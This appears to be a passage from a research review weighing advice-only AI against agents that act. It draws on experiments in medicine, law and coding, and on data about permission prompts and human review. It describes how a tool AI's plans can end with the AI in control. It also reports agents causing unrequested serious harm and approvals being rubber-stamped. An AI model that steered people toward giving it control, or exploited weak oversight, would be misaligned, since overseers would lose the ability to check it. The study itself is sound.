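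Gwern grants that even an agent with the right goal needs enough data to learn not to act where action doesn't help, and a long enough future for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the losses. These conditions are easiest to meet in tasks that come up thousands of times and where mistakes do little harm. A system that handles one merger or one war won't get that practice.

The proof also leaves out harm. It still applies to the helpfulness cost, which excludes harm by definition. But the omission matters a great deal to anyone who takes the proof as a reason to build agents, because the larger set also contains the worst things a system could do.

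Wang (2026) compares the two more carefully in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*. In this model, a passive oracle's chance of giving any particular answer to a question never changes. An agentic oracle can pursue a goal, act on resources such as files, or both. Passive oracles are a special case of agentic ones. Wang proves that an agentic oracle can be cheaper for the same quality of work, because it can remember what has happened, while a user has to keep reminding a passive one. If each of 100 steps adds a page to the record and the user sends the whole record every time, the passive oracle receives 5,050 pages instead of 100.

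Wang also shows how acting can cause failures that more effort won't fix. A bad answer from a passive oracle usually means asking one more question, but a bad action may put the goal permanently out of reach, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file. If a job has ten unavoidable steps and each carries a 2% chance of such a loss, no amount of computing can raise the chance of success above 82%. A person who follows an AI's advice through the same ten steps also risks a loss at each one, so limiting the AI to advice helps here only if the person catches some of the mistakes.

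### A predictor without goals in a system that searches

Another of Wang's results favours the passive oracle. If an agent's inner workings are fully known and amount to a program that queries a passive oracle, anyone can run that program openly and get the same results without using more tokens. The combined system still acts, but its plans are in code that people can read. Wang calls the condition strong and often unrealistic, since companies keep their agents' workings private.

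Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the Scientist AI proposal, builds on a similar separation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards it for what happens after people use its estimates. An appendix covers an objection like Gwern's, that a competitive AI has to run experiments, look things up and ask questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system as a whole can do these things while the predictor has no goals. People, or ordinary program code that people can audit, decide what to search for and when.

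In this design, the predictor may use a tool only under three conditions. The tool must make the answer to the current question more accurate, its results may enter the predictor only as information, and its use must not train the predictor to steer the world. A travel system built this way might look up an airline's status page because the delay is its largest source of uncertainty. The code would record that the airline had posted a two-hour delay at 2:10, as the airline's claim and not as a fact, and the predictor would revise its estimate that the traveller arrives by nine.

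This recovers a good part of what Gwern says a tool must lose. The system can search, calculate and consult its records. It can also think for longer about hard questions, because a companion model generates intermediate arguments for the predictor to evaluate. It can even learn what to look up, provided that success is measured by better predictions and not by some result in the world. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam came from abilities of roughly this kind, although nobody has shown that a predictor built to these rules would score as well.

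An advice-only AI can work out which experiment would be most informative, but a laboratory has to run it. If people do so, the experiment is still well chosen but takes longer. If the system's code operates the laboratory itself, the delay shrinks, but the system is no longer advice-only, whatever kind of predictor it contains.

Under this design, the predictor does not learn from the consequences of its own choices. Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument does not cover training the predictor through interaction, with feedback on the results. That excludes YouTube's method and appears to exclude AlphaGo's self-play, at least for the predictor itself. A separate program might play the games and pass on the records, but the predictor would then be learning second-hand, and the records can omit information needed to make the decision.

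The economic gains also require action in the world, because someone still has to buy the seat however good the forecast is. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent built around the predictor to later work, so they answer the argument about intelligence much better than the one about speed.

### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Stuart Armstrong noticed that an AI limited to giving advice may recommend lifting that limit. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else they have. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

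The recommendation does not have to be explicit. It could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would make it an agent in practice.

One commenter objected that a tool with a finite instruction, such as to do something and then stop, has no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still make it an agent. Another commenter thought the scenario too vague to teach much. Armstrong agreed that he had shown the effect only in a toy example, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

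Despite the essay's title, the argument doesn't require the tool to have goals. A traveller who asks how to avoid missing replacement flights at night should probably hear that a program with a credit card could book them. That is good advice, and the tool ranks it first because acting is worth more than advising in this case. The user can tell the tool to leave out plans that give an AI control, but the best remaining plan may be much worse. Plans that give an AI control less obviously are harder to exclude, because somebody first has to notice that a long and sensible-looking plan ends with the AI in charge.

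## How much good advice is lost when a person makes the decision?

Researchers have measured this loss by giving the same task to people working alone, to an AI working alone, and to people who can consult the AI. If people score h on their own, the AI scores a, and people with its advice score c, the share of the AI's advantage that reaches the final decision is

(c − h) / (a − h).

A share of 0% means the advice made no difference, and 100% means advised people did as well as the AI. The share falls below zero if the advice made people's decisions worse, and it exceeds 100% if people added something the AI lacked. Experiments have produced results across this whole range, so no single figure describes how much advice people waste. The share also covers only the decision itself, not delays or tasks that people can't carry out.

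### Two trials with doctors

The best-known result comes from a late 2023 experiment reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

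The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained only 2 points of the model's 18-point advantage, or 11%. But the trial was small, and the effect of access to GPT-4 could plausibly lie anywhere between −4 and 8 points, so the true share might be zero or above 40%.

Some of the loss may also come from how the doctors prompted GPT-4. For the test of GPT-4 working alone, the researchers had refined the prompt over several rounds and pasted in the whole case. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and more than half of those with access to GPT-4 used language models less than once a month. Better training for doctors or a better interface could recover this part of the loss without letting the AI decide anything.

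Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which tested the same model on treatment and follow-up. The 92 doctors in this trial answered questions such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance, where the right choice depends on the patient's circumstances. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 35.7%, doctors with it scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Access to GPT-4 therefore closed 91% of the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

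The scoring may explain part of the contrast. In the treatment trial, doctors earned points for every reasonable suggestion and lost none for wrong ones, so they could gain by adding the model's ideas to their own. But doctors often have to give up their own view to gain from advice on a diagnosis. The 91% is also uncertain, because it is a ratio of two small differences and GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

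### Where members of the public lost the advice

People without medical training did worse still. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a much larger experiment. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios as if they were at home. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

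When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the users, so the share of the models' advantage passed on to users was negative. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. The users' choices were about as good as the control group's, so the share passed on for this decision was near zero.

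In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the user received any correct suggestion, and at least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer.

The earlier loss came largely from facts that users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

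The later loss seems to come more from trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones than from stubbornness. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users then listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Some of this loss comes simply from shortening the list, because the score gave credit for at least one relevant condition and a shorter list will sometimes leave out the right one.

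Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. A developer who tested a medical adviser only on simulated users would therefore greatly overestimate how much of its advice real users take up.

### Underweighting and double-counting

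In an experiment with 227 radiologists, an AI's advice did not improve their accuracy on average, even though radiologists know which facts matter (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays, estimated the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

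The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance, so the share of its advantage that reached their diagnoses was about zero. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. They did better when its predictions were confident but worse when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never had, did improve their diagnoses, so they had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

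Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. One is underweighting, which means giving the AI's evidence too little influence. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1 in favour, and independent evidence from the AI points the other way at 9 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of pneumonia. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight treats it as 3 to 1, because 3 is the square root of 9. That gives odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance, so the radiologist reports pneumonia despite the AI's good advice.

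The other error is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist notices a faint shadow that makes pneumonia three times as likely as not, and the AI's estimate of 3 to 1 is based on the same shadow. The odds should stay at 3 to 1, a 75% chance, because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure.

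Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only underweight an AI's advice still benefit from it, though less than they could. Double-counting can make them worse off than if they had never seen the advice. An accurate adviser can therefore help in some cases, do harm in others and produce no gain overall.

Given these errors, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with advice, so the loss depends partly on how well people use the advice. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the study, suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help a team more than a stronger one if it drew on information that the person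 didn't already have.

Underweighting may not be the right description. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each was to be over 21. An AI then predicted "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and revised estimates, people moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's prediction. They moved most when it contradicted a view they held strongly, and hardly at all when it agreed with one.

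The formula that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts almost the reverse, that people who were nearly certain would change their estimates least. Two other models fitted the faces data better. In one of them, people move part of the way to the closest estimate that is compatible with the recommendation. Someone who already thinks the person is probably over 21 has no reason to move if the advice agrees. The result may not apply to radiology, because these participants saw only a verdict, while the radiologists saw probabilities. But it suggests that people sometimes leave advice unused because it doesn't tell them how far to move.

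People are also slow to learn how good an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail revised their opinion of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Someone who initially underrates a good adviser will therefore keep discounting its advice for longer than the evidence justifies.

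### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most comprehensive comparison, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about advice.

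The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46), so restricting the AI to advice would have made it more helpful in those experiments. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than people alone by 0.74. If we treat these as distances on one scale, advice closed about 58% of the gap between people and the AI. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures are averages of separately standardised results. It is still far above the 11% in the diagnosis trial, which suggests that the most famous result is not typical.

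Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with advice, which closed 78% of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice, better than either they or the AI did alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that people waste the most advice on the tasks where they need it most.

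The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and tended to show gains when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Explanations and confidence scores made no clear difference on average.

These experiments may exaggerate the loss, because most of them gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the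 better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero.

None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, and it would mean that the loss varies with how quickly people find out whether the advice was good. For example, a traveller knows by the next day whether a recommended connection worked, but a radiologist may never find out whether the advice was right, because most of the chest conditions that Agarwal and colleagues studied have no definitive test.

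### Experiments in which advice worked

Several experiments reported in 2026 are more encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. Before ruling for the debt collector, the court must check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that judged whether each requirement was met and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the case file. They then had 66 law students review real cases, half of them with the assistant.

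Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were about 88% accurate alone and 94% accurate with the assistant, and the assistant alone was about 93% accurate. The share is therefore around 120%, although the advised students' small lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. The advised students also worked 26% faster and caught most of the assistant's errors. But on one requirement, whether the sum the creditor requested matched the original complaint, they did barely better than the unaided students, and the assistant alone did better than both.

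The highlighted passages probably explain much of this success. It can take several minutes to find the date of a last payment in 55 pages of documents, but only seconds to check a quotation that contains it. However, the students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff spend about four. People with less time might check less and miss more errors.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%, so the players did better than they could have by only choosing between the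 AIs' answers.

This probably overstates how much advice can help elsewhere. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, and the players got extra time to think before their final answer. But when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct one 64.5% of the time.

The quiz also included a rare test of letting the AI act. On another type of question, the AI teammates could answer without permission, and a wrong answer cost the team points. The players could mute them. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs at times than they would have by leaving them on throughout. For those teams, unrestricted permission to act would have made the AIs less helpful. (The AIs varied widely in quality, from about 30% to 80% accuracy, so this may not hold for a uniformly good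 system.)

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected the questions on which a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was least confident. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But they improved mainly where the model's suggestions were correct, by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so they had not become much better at correcting it.

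Across the wider set of questions, people could contribute less. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and only 8.9% were questions that it got wrong and people got right. A system that sent each question to either the model or people, depending on which seemed more confident, scored 69.3%, a gain of only 0.4 points over the model alone.

| Experiment | People alone | With advice | AI alone | Share of the AI's advantage that got through |
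|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, naming conditions | Higher than with advice | Under 34.5% | 94.9% | Below 0% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions the AI was unsure of | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% | 106% |
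| Gor and colleagues, quiz, against the better AI answer | 42.8% | 81.7% | 77.6% | 112% |
| Worledge and colleagues, debt cases | 88% | 94% | 93% | About 120% |

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

People can catch most of an AI's mistakes and still do worse than the AI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and varied how a 2024 version of GPT-4 presented its advice. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. A diagnosis alone raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

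With step-by-step explanations, the radiologists followed correct diagnoses more than 90% of the time and wrong ones about 30% of the time. With the list, they adopted the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Seeing the reasoning seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. Part of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

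The model alone still beat every group of radiologists, and a short calculation shows why. Out of 100 cases, the model gets 80 right. If radiologists follow 92% of that correct advice, they keep about 74 right answers and lose about 6. They also reject 14 of the model's 20 errors, but they gain a right answer only if they then find the correct diagnosis themselves. They would have to do that in nearly half of those 14 cases to make up for the 6 they lost.

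This gets harder as the model improves. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would reject between 7 and 8 right answers and only 3 or 4 wrong ones. Even if they corrected all the wrong answers they rejected, they would make about 9 errors per 100 cases, compared with the model's 5.

They might behave differently, though. The operations researcher Gérard Cachon, speaking with Moehring on the programme that Wharton Human AI Research summarises, argues that people check an AI's advice less carefully as it makes fewer mistakes, because careful checking becomes less worthwhile. People who accept nearly all the advice lose very little good advice, but they come close to delegating the decision to the AI and will let through most of its remaining errors.

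### What the AI alone was given

These gaps are an imperfect measure of what is lost when an AI may only give advice, mainly because the AI working alone often had an easier job than an acting system would have. In the diagnosis trial, clinicians had already examined the patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them up. GPT-4 scored 92% working from that summary. An AI running the consultation itself would have to get the facts from the patient, and might well miss some. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight.

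In the experiment with the public, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Roughly two-fifths of the gap between the models' accuracy and their users' therefore arose before users had a correct suggestion to follow or ignore. An AI with authority to act would lose much of this accuracy too if it relied on the same patients for its facts. It might recover some by consulting medical records or ordering tests, but an adviser could ask for those as well.

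Two of the experiments largely avoid this problem. The court assistant worked from the same files as the students, including scanned pages, and the X-ray classifier worked from the actual images. The share was about 120% for the court assistant and about zero for the X-ray classifier, so avoiding the problem doesn't settle whether people waste advice. The difference fits the explanations above, since the students could check the assistant's evidence on the page, whereas the radiologists received only a probability and had to work out how much of it they already knew.

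Advice can also help in the care of real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews large randomised trials of AI in cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In a trial of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when an AI pointed out suspicious areas, compared with 40.4% without it. Neither comparison included an AI working alone, so we can't calculate what share of its advantage over unaided doctors remained when doctors made the decisions.

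All of these results also come from models well behind the current ones. The diagnosis trial used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, the experiment with the public used models from 2024, and the newest model in the table is the small GPT-5-mini. Sánchez searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies in July and August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues.

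A current model might ask for the facts that users leave out, so less would be lost before it gives any advice. It would also outperform the people it advises by more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is better than people at a task, people working with the AI do worse than the AI alone. Which effect is larger is an open question, and a trial would need all three groups to settle it.

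## How much output is lost when a person must approve each step?

Programmers who let an AI coding agent work without asking permission for each step ship about 25% more code changes, according to the company that sells the agent. If the approvals caused the whole difference, requiring them would reduce output by a fifth, from 125 changes to 100. Software is the best-measured case because developers can run the same model under different permissions.

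Step approval is less restrictive than an advice-only rule, under which the programmer would also have to make every edit and run every command. The figures for step approval therefore probably understate how much output is lost when an AI may only give advice.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files, run commands and send code to shared servers. It used to ask the user to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers so that an automated check reviews the actions instead. In support of the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

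Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users clearly find the prompts a nuisance. About 62% had bypassed them at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

The plan rejections suggest that people have more to contribute when deciding what the agent should do than when checking each command. A user may reject a good plan just to add a detail. But if people improve the plans they send back, removing plan approval could make the agent less helpful, whereas removing the prompts for each command mostly saves time. Having people approve plans instead of individual steps might therefore reduce the output lost to step approval.

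Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

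The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not what for. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly three-quarters.

Approvals take a lot of time for each mistake they prevent. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds. At the measured rate, a developer would spend about 20 hours answering 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command caught. Those hours are worth spending if the command would have deleted a company's customer records, but a check that catches more with less effort would be a better use of the time.

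Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, though, and the flagged sessions don't show how common such harm is overall.

### Why the 25% is only a correlation

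The 25% figure covers business customers who adopted the automatic setting. It counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main program. People who choose to let an agent run may already be more productive, or may have work that better suits an agent. They may also adopt the setting just as they start a busy project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Before they used any AI tools, the early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. A simple comparison of the two groups would have attributed this existing lead to the tools.

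The 25% figure could also be too low because many users who hadn't adopted the automatic setting had already turned off some approval prompts, so they weren't under strict step approval. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output, and it gives no range of uncertainty. It also sells the product and published the figure while announcing the new default, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

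A randomised test would assign developers by lot either to approve each step or to let the agent run freely. Assigning whole teams would be better, because a developer who submits more changes also adds to their teammates' review queue. Both groups would use the same model, and the step-approval group could not switch off the prompts. The researchers would compare the groups as assigned, even if some people broke the rules, and would count working software and hours of human effort as well as pull requests. A third group could receive the agent's commands as text and run them by hand. Comparing that group with the one whose agent ran freely would directly measure how much output is lost when an AI may only give advice.

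### How long an agent could work between approvals

The output lost to step approval also depends on how much an agent could do without interruption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

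An agent that asks for permission once for every ten minutes of human work it replaces would need six approvals for a one-hour task and 162 for a 27-hour task. More than two-thirds of those 162 would come after the first 50, by which point Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20.

Step approval also requires someone to be available. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. If those agents needed approval for each step, one that first requested approval just after the engineers left at 6 p.m. would do nothing for 15 hours, until they returned at 9 a.m., even though answering the request might take ten seconds.

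METR's figures overstate how long an agent can safely work alone. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so someone still has to check its work for failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

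Company data are consistent with this. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that estimates extrapolated from METR's measure of the length of task agents complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents in ordinary work therefore probably need checking much more often than every 27 hours, though even a few hours of work between checks is far more than one command.

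### How much freedom people actually give

As users gain experience with an agent, they give it more freedom. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

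Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This shows that people can intervene less without getting worse results. But intervening less may not have caused the improvement, because Anthropic released better models during that period, which could explain both changes.

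Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that would take a person five hours in half an hour, which is well within the longest turns. Better evidence for a gap is that those turns lengthened steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that users were catching up with what the models could already do, although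 they may also have been bringing longer tasks.

People approve steps least often on the most complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so most approvals in these systems would guard against mistakes that someone could undo. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate how often people were involved.

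### More code, but not much more software

Writing code is one stage in making software, and people still do much of the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gains from AI remain after the later stages. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

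The tools had three levels of freedom. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent takes a whole task and returns a finished pull request. The table shows the output each type added 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
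|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Together, the three types raised commits by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents. These agents can't publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate their effect on releases. Without the agents, commits still rose by about 145%, nearly five times the increase in releases.

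The results also give a rough idea of how much output is lost to step-by-step supervision. Adding autonomous agents to the other two types raised total commits by about 14% and total pull requests by about 40%. Among the most active quarter of developers, commits by autonomous agents amounted to only 7% of earlier output. But developers chose their own tools, and those with autonomous agents also used supervised ones heavily, so the study doesn't compare the same work under two sets of permissions. It can't show whether less supervision led to more finished software.

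Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the work it receives with effort of its own, such as reviewing. An elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra code is worthless unless review effort grows with it. Their results fit a σ of 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for review. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply a stage's output by at most

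(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the incoming work rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the limit is 1.26, so infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 26%. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 2, the same as Amdahl's law when people do half of the work. The formula assumes that people put no extra effort into the later stages. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more of it reviewing, so the real limit is probably higher.

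Users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four online marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

### What happened to the reviewers at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked developers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining rise came from AI, because it reached everyone at once and nobody had assigned the tools at random.

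The company as a whole was soon producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author. An agent that doesn't have to wait for permission to run a command may finish sooner, but its work may then just wait for review.

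People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the company coped mostly by handing review to automated tools. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became lighter, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

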